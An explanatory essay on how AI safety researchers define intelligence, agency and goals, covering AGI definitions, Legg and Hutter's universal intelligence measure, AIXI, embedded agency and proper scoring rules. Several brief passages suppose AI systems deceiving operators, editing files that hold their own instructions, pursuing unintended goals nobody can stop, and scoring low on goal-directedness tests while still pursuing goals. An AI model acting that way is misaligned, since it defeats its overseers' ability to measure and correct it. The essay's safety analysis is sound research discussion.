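# Defining agency, optimization and values for AI safety through prediction, world models and utility

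## Why AI safety researchers set the word "intelligence" aside

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. A central concern is a system that pursues something its builders did not intend, and is competent enough that nobody can easily stop it. To discuss this risk, researchers need words for how such a system predicts the results of its actions and how it chooses which action to take. Everyday English uses "intelligence" for both, but two people can disagree about whether a machine is truly intelligent while agreeing about everything it can do.

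The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on a podcast whether the quest for "true AI" is a great existential risk. According to the write-up *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, they spent a good part of their time on the meaning of "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people really mean by incomplete instructions, and that a machine that failed to do so should not be called intelligent. Even if she is right about the word, a machine that carries out incomplete instructions literally and with great skill is equally dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent.

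Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, recommends dropping the word in such arguments and saying what one means. The title refers to a party game in which a player has to get a partner to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying "bat", "hit" or "pitch". He illustrates the advice with the old argument over whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. One person says it does, meaning vibrations in the air, while the other disagrees because they take "sound" to mean an experience in somebody's head. Once both explain what they mean, they have nothing left to argue about.

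This mistake is far easier to make with "intelligence" than with "sound". *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist E. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter condensed what the definitions share into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also put into mathematical form. Muehlhauser started from their phrase and arrived at "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means pushing the world into a small set of states that rank high in some ordering. He asked readers to substitute this phrase wherever he wrote "intelligence",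 even if they disagreed with it as a definition.

Some safety researchers prefer to say "capabilities" or "competence" instead of "intelligence". "Intelligence" makes people think of consciousness or human feeling, and a system needs neither to be dangerous. Critics can also dismiss each new achievement as not real intelligence and then raise the standard. People associate the word with mathematics more than with politics, although a talent for manipulation may matter more to whether a system could overpower anyone. The word is also abstract enough to become an ideal that no actual machine could meet, whereas "competence" prompts people to ask what the system is competent at. But "capabilities" can mislead too. It suggests a list of separate skills from which a builder could simply leave out deception, when skill at deceiving people may come along with a general skill at modelling the world.

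Yudkowsky and Soares defend the word in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on extinction risk from AI. They argue that something real separates humans from chimpanzees, whether or not anyone can define it, since over thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. Similarly, a forest fire burns people who don't understand combustion. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a thing must be defined before it can be dangerous, but it doesn't make definitions unnecessary. People can flee a fire without knowing any chemistry, but an engineer who has to certify that a wall will hold one back for an hour must know what to measure. In practice, much as Muehlhauser advised, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" for the capabilities of predicting and steering the world, and leave open what internal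 processes produce them.

### The dispute over "AGI"

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same problem. People use it loosely for AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the disagreement over its meaning to conflicting values. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, because calling a behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval of it. Each definition of AGI therefore includes a choice about what is worth doing. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", which ranks other work lower. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a body, since the machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. Researchers at Google DeepMind, however, left physical tasks out of their "Levels of AGI".

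*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace the argument over definitions with a numerical score. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities, weights each at 10%, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These totals depend heavily on the equal weights. Because vision and hearing are two of the ten abilities, a system that handled only text could not score above 80%, even if it surpassed every human at reasoning.

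Others think AI has already reached the threshold. In *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Johnson reports for the University of California that they require breadth and depth of ability, but not perfection, a body or a human-like architecture. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that success on benchmarks does not by itself imply general intelligence. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser collected researchers' reactions that month in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google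 dates AGI to the first large language models. Joscha Bach withholds the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used six families of definition to assess the claim that present systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychometric profile or efficiency at learning new skills. The economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sixth position does not allow yes-or-no verdicts at all. A single author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold up, but the disagreement among them is harder to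 dismiss. Aguilera Briones adds that alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, continues without the AGI label.

### Ability and power

The natural replacement for "intelligence" is the ability to achieve goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave roughly that definition when someone asked him what intelligence is. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) added that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived by the same standard. He conceded that he had defined power. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and argues that powerful people get their way mostly because others trust them or accept their authority.

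Muehlhauser had addressed a version of this objection fifteen years earlier. He noted that if Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more of his goals without being any more intelligent, so he proposed dividing a system's power to optimize by the resources it uses. A president's authority is a resource in the same sense. John McCarthy's definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, similarly limits intelligence to "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. But nobody knows how to convert dollars, soldiers, trust and computing time into a common unit, so the division can't yet be carried out. Treating authority as a resource also doesn't account for dictators who started with very little of it and were good at getting more.

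Legg and Hutter's phrase "a wide range of environments" holds up better than Patel's paraphrase, "a wide range of domains". A head of state's authority carries over from trade to war to housing, but not to an environment where nobody recognises the office. A dictator's record shows success from one starting position. A test of ability in Legg and Hutter's sense would have to place the same person in many other positions, most of which would not come with an army.

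Patel thinks the tasks companies train models on, such as coding, correlate only weakly with power, so he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary capitalist ways rather than one AI to outthink the world. Readers replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it has learned, and that intelligence can contribute strongly to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Who is right depends on facts about AI systems and institutions, but the question can't be posed if "intelligence" is defined to include resources as well as ability.

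### The basic vocabulary

The terms that safety researchers use instead describe a loop. A system receives an observation and takes an action, and the action changes the system's surroundings, which supply the next observation. The *environment* is everything outside the system that its actions affect and its observations come from. A *policy* is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what it has observed, so every machine with inputs and outputs has one. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour is well described as pursuing goals based on its beliefs, which is true of far fewer machines.

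Take a courier who has to cross a river. The bridge route takes 10 minutes if the bridge is open and 40 if it is closed and she has to turn back. The long road always takes 20. A sign ahead shows green or red. Her *world model* is the information from which she can predict what the environment will do, including in response to her actions: say, that the bridge is open 90% of the time when the sign is green and 20% of the time when it is red. Her *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, here the minutes the trip takes with a minus sign in front. The *expected utility* of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome *o* is if she takes that action:

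EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

On green, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−40) = −13, which is higher than the road's −20. On red, the bridge has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−40) = −34, so the road is better. Her policy is therefore to take the bridge on green and the road on red.

A *prior* is the probability the courier gives a hypothesis before she sees any evidence. If the sign is green half the time, her prior that the bridge is open is 55%, and without a sign she would take the road. *Regret* is how far a system's performance falls short of the best achievable. A courier who ignored the sign and always took the road would lose 7 minutes on green days, or 3.5 minutes a trip on average. *Reward* is a number that a learning system receives during training or operation, like a bonus for fast deliveries. The system may end up pursuing something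 else.

Now suppose the courier takes the road even on green. She may distrust the sign and think the bridge is less than two-thirds likely to be open, which makes the road the better choice. Or she may trust the sign completely but dread being late. If she assigns a closed bridge a utility of −200 instead of −40, the expected utility of taking the bridge on green falls to −29. An observer who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she distrusts the sign or dreads being late. This is one reason researchers want to look inside AI systems as well as watch their behavior.

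### Four test systems

Four familiar systems are a good test of any definition built from these terms. The simplest is a falling stone. It reaches the ground from almost any height, but it observes nothing, and if someone slides a table underneath, it stops on the table. A thermostat responds to what it senses, switching the heating on and off to keep the room near the same temperature on mild and cold days. If it has anything like beliefs, they amount to a single reading.

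A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and uses those scores to pick a move. The best programs beat every human player, but they model only the game, and none of the moves available to them can stop a person from switching them off.

The fourth system is a language model that its developers trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. If someone tells it to find a software fault, it reads files, runs commands and changes its approach when a test fails. An hour later it may be working just as persistently on a different task. It is the only one of the four systems that people fear, and it is the hardest to classify because it is unclear how much the goal belongs to the model and how much to the instruction.

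### What a definition must do

To improve on "intelligence", a definition has to specify what to measure and on which system. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to infer the goal for itself. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its score therefore depends on whether the adapter counts as part of the system being measured.

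The definition also has to exclude some systems. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, because one can always write a function that assigns 1 to whatever the system actually does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, a falling stone is a perfect maximizer, which is true but useless because the same is true of every system.

A definition for AI safety should pick out properties that are relevant to safety. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, planning is one of five narrow abilities under reasoning, and musical judgement is one of five under hearing. That is reasonable for describing human-like cognition, but a small rise in the total score could come from either ability and would not show whether the system had become more likely to deceive its operators.

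The hardest requirement, from *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022), is that a definition must still work when somebody optimizes against it. Wentworth tells a story of a Soviet factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, then a few lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks something valuable stops tracking it once people or machines optimize hard for the measure. A definition of goal-directedness would face the same pressure if a company trained its models to score low on it, since training might produce models that score low and still pursue goals.

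Wentworth thinks some definitions avoid this, and he calls them "True Names". Suppose engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about the data inside. If they only ensure that the signal and the data have zero correlation, a clever adversary can still extract information. For example, if the data is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the signal is the square of the data, the correlation is zero, but the signal always reveals whether the data is 0. Zero *mutual information* is a stronger condition. It holds only when the signal and the data are statistically independent, in which case even a clever adversary can learn nothing about the data from the signal.

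One reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements, and that in the physical world it is never exactly zero. Wentworth answered that small errors are harmless as long as they stay small everywhere. If a stand-in for the true utility function is never off by more than ε, then the option that maximizes the stand-in is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the stand-in can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Goodhart's law causes harm where the stand-in is not even roughly right, and strong optimization tends to lead to such cases. The reader replied that finite samples of a black box do not guarantee a good approximation either. Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument for a device that engineers design part by part, but a trained neural network is much closer to the reader's black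 box.

He admits that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. They used markets and reputations to solve the nail problem long before economists had a robust theory of either. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and without the right definition they had no way to tell in advance. For alignment, he wants True Names for concepts including optimization, goals and world models, so that researchers could inspect a trained system and find out whether it contains an optimizer with a goal nobody intended. Before accepting a candidate definition, he requires researchers to show, by proof and by experiment, that systems which satisfy it also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

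## Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence

The phrase "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" leaves open which goals count, how wide the range is, and how to weigh success in one environment against failure in another. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) settled these questions with a formula that gives any policy a single score.

Goals enter the formula as reward, which the environment sends along with each observation. Chess becomes an environment that gives a reward for winning, so anyone who specifies the environment has also specified the goal. The range includes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1. The score is a weighted sum:

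Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all these environments. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of the policy π in the environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

### Complexity, prediction and AIXI

K stands for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. The record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a trillion bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities.

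The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the formal theory, that language is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. But an interpreter lets one language run another's programs, so changing the language adds at most the length of the interpreter to any K.

The weights come from a prediction method Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the data, but "add 2" is simpler. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have generated the data and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the length of the program. It then raises or lowers each weight according to how well the program predicts, and its forecast is the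 weighted average of the programs' predictions.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the programs to experts whom the predictor trusts to different degrees. Suppose the best expert is a ten-bit program, with a prior of 1/1024. Its share of the trust grows whenever it predicts better than the average. If we measure loss in bits (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened), the predictor's total loss never exceeds the expert's by more than ten bits, however long the sequence. An awkward programming language therefore raises that bound by only a limited amount, at most 100 bits if it needs a 100-bit interpreter.

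Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they consider it rational to prefer simple hypotheses, a principle known as Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on performance in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. Legg and Hutter also argue mathematically that infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. This shows that some must count for more than others, but not that the simple ones should.

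Hutter had already used such weights to define an ideal agent called *AIXI*. It gives each environment μ a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)) and updates these probabilities after every observation and reward. It considers every possible plan, including how the plan would respond to later observations, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. AIXI maximizes Υ, so no policy has a higher Υ. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this framework as the best current understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit. According to the paper, training a large model to predict internet text approximates the predictor in AIXI, and adding search and planning would turn the model into a general agent.

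### A toy version

Suppose there are only three environments. In each, a policy presses a left or right button four times and earns ¼ for every press the environment rewards. "Trap" rewards left, but pressing right once ends all rewards. "Right" always rewards right. "Alternation" rewards any press that differs from the one before. One policy always presses left. The other is a simple learner that starts with right, repeats a press that earned a reward, and switches after one that didn't.

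| Environment | Always-left earns | Learner earns | Bits in language A | Bits in language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternation | 0 | ½ | 3 | 1 |

In language A, always-left scores ½ × 1 = 0.5, and the learner scores ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × ½ ≈ 0.31. In language B, always-left scores ⅛ × 1 = 0.125, and the learner scores ¼ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.5. Changing the language reverses their ranking, even though neither policy's behavior changes.

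Under the full measure, a falling stone is a policy that ignores its observations. It still scores above zero, because some environments reward any behaviour. A thermostat responds to its latest reading, but whether it scores higher than the stone depends on how one translates each environment's observations into temperatures. The chess computer Deep Blue, which Legg and Hutter discuss, would score very low because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations. A language model that can read a record of its past rewards and change its approach would presumably score higher than all of these, though nobody has calculated its score.

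This order is sensible as a ranking of competence. But the environment supplies the goal, so a high score shows that a system could pursue many different goals, but not which one it would pursue if left to itself. Determining that would require something like a utility function derived from the system's own preferences.

### How much the language matters

Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the language could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that, without further restrictions on the language, the effect can be as large as possible.

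Their main construction works like the trap in the toy version. It starts with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, and defines an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, the agent gets zero reward forever, which they call hell. The construction uses a language in which this environment is so easy to describe that AIXI starts out about 99% sure of being in it. AIXI then expects less than 0.01 reward from any deviation, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns that it isn't in this environment, because the environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions until the agent deviates.

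As a result, an AIXI that uses one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score in some language. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the built-in policy gets every third bit right, AIXI also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get about half.

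An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct that prior. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because it is given the next symbol whatever it predicted.

Such languages are hard to exclude as unnatural. Leike and Hutter calculate that the 0.01 version needs only seven extra bits to run programs written in the ordinary language. An interpreter that runs the 0.01 version's programs in the ordinary language has to include the favoured policy, so a limit on its length would rule out elaborate policies but not "do nothing", which is very short. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, and found that his method gives no answer. None of this shows that the languages programmers use would make AIXI behave badly,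 but nobody has a principled way to choose among them.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best achievable in every computable environment, whatever the language. This remedy is undesirable for a powerful AI system, because the agent must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into an inescapable trap, because nothing better is then achievable.

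### A definition nobody can compute

Even with an agreed language, no program can calculate Υ exactly, because there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given string. A shorter program might eventually produce it too. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept properly and accept that tests only approximate it. Wentworth's case for True Names relies on the same point.

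For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest generating many environments at random and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts running time. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem and acknowledged that turning the definition into a test is not straightforward.

AIXI is uncomputable too, and it considers only computable environments, so none of them can contain AIXI itself. No approximation of the score can solve this problem. AIXI's predictions still can't be much worse than those of any computable predictor. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, the known guarantees for its actions require the true environment to be among those it considers.

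### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what is missing. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined inputs and outputs, and she is smaller than her world. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy *embedded*.

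AIXI is outside its environment, like Alexei, while every real AI system is part of its environment, like Emmy. For example, a language model might be able to run commands on the computer that stores its instructions, and so change its later behaviour by editing a file. The measure requires an agent boundary between the agent and its environment, but it doesn't determine which side that file is on.

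Self-knowledge can also make the formula for expected utility undefined. To evaluate the bridge, the courier needs the probability of each outcome given that she takes the bridge. This is the probability that she takes it and the outcome occurs, divided by the probability that she takes it. If she can predict with certainty that she will take the road, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

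An agent that chooses by searching for proofs about what each option would earn can fail in a worse way. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent, which can take either $5 or $10. If it searches long enough, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that it will prove that taking the $10 earns nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no mistake. The agent never takes the $10, and in logic this makes any statement of the form "if it takes the $10, then ..." true.

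Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rational action by making the agent far larger than its world. An embedded agent has to solve different problems, which a good approximation of AIXI would not solve. They don't object to AIXI being too slow to run, since a theory can be useful without being practical.

### Repairs

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations together as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analysed this variant, called joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They considered an environment in which the reward, 0 or 1, repeats the agent's last action. AIXI's usual predictor learns this rule, but they proved that some sequence of actions drives the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards towards zero.

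An adversary chooses the actions in this proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so it may still behave well in practice. The failure also depends on a technicality, which is that Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

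An older approach uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle. If a program asks what it is about to do and then does the opposite, the oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random. An agent with access to the oracle can include itself and others like it among its hypotheses.

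Kusum (2026) proved in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this also fixes the failure to learn the copying rule. Given a reflective oracle, Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable rule about part of a sequence, even if the rest follows no computable pattern. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and matches the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The oracle ensures that this hypothesis is among those the predictor averages over, so the predictor can't do much worse than the hypothesis. The total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 0.35 × (K + C), where K is the rule's complexity and C is a constant. The result also covers rules that specify only probabilities, and it is still unknown whether the ordinary predictor can learn such rules.

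In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) built an agent whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. They proved that there is a universal predictor that can consistently consider universes containing other agents that use the same predictor. Such agents can learn to predict one another without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict". They can also cooperate with exact copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. This cooperation depends on a contested decision rule, under which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice.

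*From AGI to ASI* credits Meulemans and colleagues with addressing AIXI's inability to model itself or other AIXIs. The credit is fair, but much of the difference between Alexei and Emmy remains. The agent's history still alternates between actions and observations, so the boundary between agent and environment is as sharp as before. These fixes also still need a prior over programs, and Leike and Hutter's argument applies to any Bayesian agent whose prior can be chosen freely.

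Demski and Garrabrant had already objected that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter are more optimistic because a program can approximate some reflective oracles, getting closer the longer it runs, and no one has shown this for AIXI. But they too consider the need for unlimited computing power a serious weakness, and say it is unclear how the theory would apply to an agent that repeatedly improves itself.

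## Whether prediction and steering are two kinds of work or one

The courier and AIXI both keep their beliefs separate from their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares build their account of intelligence on this division. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement to their 2025 book, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but they all turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares call anything intelligent if it does the work of predicting the world and steering it towards some outcomes rather than others.

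By this standard, a falling stone neither predicts nor steers. A thermostat steers one temperature and predicts almost nothing. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries, but it steers nothing outside chess. A language model given a task both predicts and steers across many subjects.

Active inference, a rival account from theoretical neuroscience, treats a goal as a kind of prediction, so that believing and acting are both ways of reducing surprise. If this is right, the division between prediction and steering might be only a choice of notation. That would matter for safety because Yudkowsky and Soares use the division to argue that training reliably improves an AI system's predictions but not its aims.

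### Why the score is a logarithm

Suppose developers want to train a system to state probabilities, and the true chance of a blue sky is 0.8. They might reward the system with the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it reports *r* for blue and 1 − *r* for not blue, its average reward is 0.8 × *r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*). An honest report of 0.8 earns 0.68, but a false report of 1 earns 0.80, so training would teach the system to claim certainty. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the 0.04 it earns when the sky isn't blue.)

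Now suppose the reward is the natural logarithm of that probability. The average becomes 0.8 × ln *r* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *r*). An honest report of 0.8 scores −0.500, a report of 0.9 scores −0.545, and a report of 1 scores minus infinity, because the outcome given zero probability sometimes happens. For any true chance *p*, the best report is *p* itself, because the slope of the average, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when it is above.

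Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the honest report gets the best average score. The logarithm is one such rule, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the Brier score as another. The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the logarithm because it also gives the same total however one divides up a question. For example, if a system gives probability 0.8 to a blue sky and 0.5 to dry ground given a blue sky, it gives 0.4 to both together. Scoring the two parts separately gives ln 0.8 + ln 0.5, which equals ln 0.4, the score for the combined answer.

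*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2022) defends the logarithm with a different argument. Suppose a score *f*(*p*) depends only on the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can move a little probability from one outcome to another and leave the rest unchanged. If the forecaster starts from an honest report, this shift must leave the average score unchanged to first order, or some dishonest report would do better. So *p* × *f*′(*p*) must be the same for every outcome, however likely, and only a multiple of the logarithm (plus a constant) has that property. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for smooth functions, and McCutcheon showed that the smoothness assumption isn't needed.

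McCutcheon's example gives a reason for the score to depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Somebody tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of landing six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. Their logarithmic scores are equal.

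The usual objection to the logarithmic score is that an infinite penalty for giving no chance to something that then happens is too harsh. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who gave the event a one-in-a-trillion chance loses only about 40 bits, and that someone who truly gave it no chance would go on betting against it forever. The economist Reinhard Selten also complained that the score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which forecasters can rarely justify. Because of this sensitivity, the logarithmic and Brier scores can rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance, and one forecaster puts it at one in ten billion while another says 10%. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score (an average penalty of 0.010 against 0.018) but worse on the logarithmic score (an average of −0.23 against −0.13, where higher is better). For rare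 catastrophes, the logarithmic ranking seems more sensible.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the log score to Kelly betting, a strategy that maximizes the average logarithm of the factor by which a gambler's money grows. At even odds on our 0.8 chance, a gambler who believes the correct probability stakes 60% of her money each round, and the logarithm of her wealth grows by 0.193 a round on average. If she thinks the chance is 0.9, she stakes 80% and it grows by only 0.148. The difference between these growth rates equals the difference between the expected log scores of the two forecasts.

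### Accuracy converges, destinations need not

Developers train language models on this score. Someone's *surprise* at an event is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(*r* ‖ *s*) = Σ *r*(*x*) × log(*r*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)), is the average extra surprise of someone who believes the distribution *s* when the truth is *r*. It is zero only if *r* and *s* are the same. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that a language model's average surprise at human text is the divergence between human writing and the model's predictions, plus a constant the model can't affect. So there is a single best set of predictions, and training pushes every model towards it.

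Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two minds with the same starting information will tend to make the same predictions as they get better at predicting. For example, any good system that predicts the view from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, not plaid. This convergence doesn't depend on using the logarithmic score, since every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected result for reporting the true probabilities.

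Steering has no such common optimum. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza counts as success for Bob and failure for Alice. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which states that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it maximized expected utility. The beliefs in such a description can be judged by how well they match reality, but the utility function can be anything.

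They use Aesop's fox to show what happens when an agent mixes prediction and steering. The fox jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them and decides they were sour. If a rabbit later offers to fetch them for a small fee and the fox refuses, he has either wasted energy jumping for grapes he didn't want or turned down grapes he did want. He would have done better not to let his failure to reach the grapes change his opinion of their taste.

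More data and computing power may well correct a system's mistakes in prediction, because the score already rewards the right answer. But if the system steers somewhere its developers don't want, more power only gets it there more reliably. Developers can score steering once they have chosen a destination, such as a win at chess, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, they have no simple score that can't be gamed to tell them whether an AI system is steering where people want. Wentworth's tiny Soviet nails are an example of what results from optimizing hard for a score that isn't quite right.

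Yudkowsky and Soares concede that prediction and steering aren't separate in practice. To predict the physical world well, a system may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change its plan halfway through because it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. They therefore doubt that anyone could build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts.

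This concession also limits how far predictions converge, because a system that chooses its own evidence may never test some of its beliefs. In Leike and Hutter's construction, AIXI believes that deviating from its policy would lead to hell, so it never deviates and never tests that belief. An agent with a different prior could see everything this AIXI sees and still disagree with it forever about what deviating would lead to. Predictions converge where they are tested, and agents that steer differently will gather different evidence.

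### Goals as predictions

Levine sets the two accounts side by side. Both give the agent a world model, which assigns probabilities to hidden states *z* (is the bridge open?) and to observations *x* in each state (is the sign green?). Ideally the agent would update its beliefs by Bayes's rule, but for a large world this requires a sum over every possible state. Active inference assumes that a limited agent instead picks a belief *q* from some manageable family. It picks the one with the lowest *variational free energy*:

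F(*q*, *x*) = E_*q*[log *q*(*z*) − log *p*(*x*, *z*)] = KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *x*)) − log *p*(*x*)

E_*q* means the average over states, weighted by the belief *q*. The first expression avoids the computationally demanding sum. The second is the distance from *q* to the correct belief plus the agent's surprise at the observation. Changing *q* doesn't affect the surprise, so minimizing the total brings *q* closer to the correct belief.

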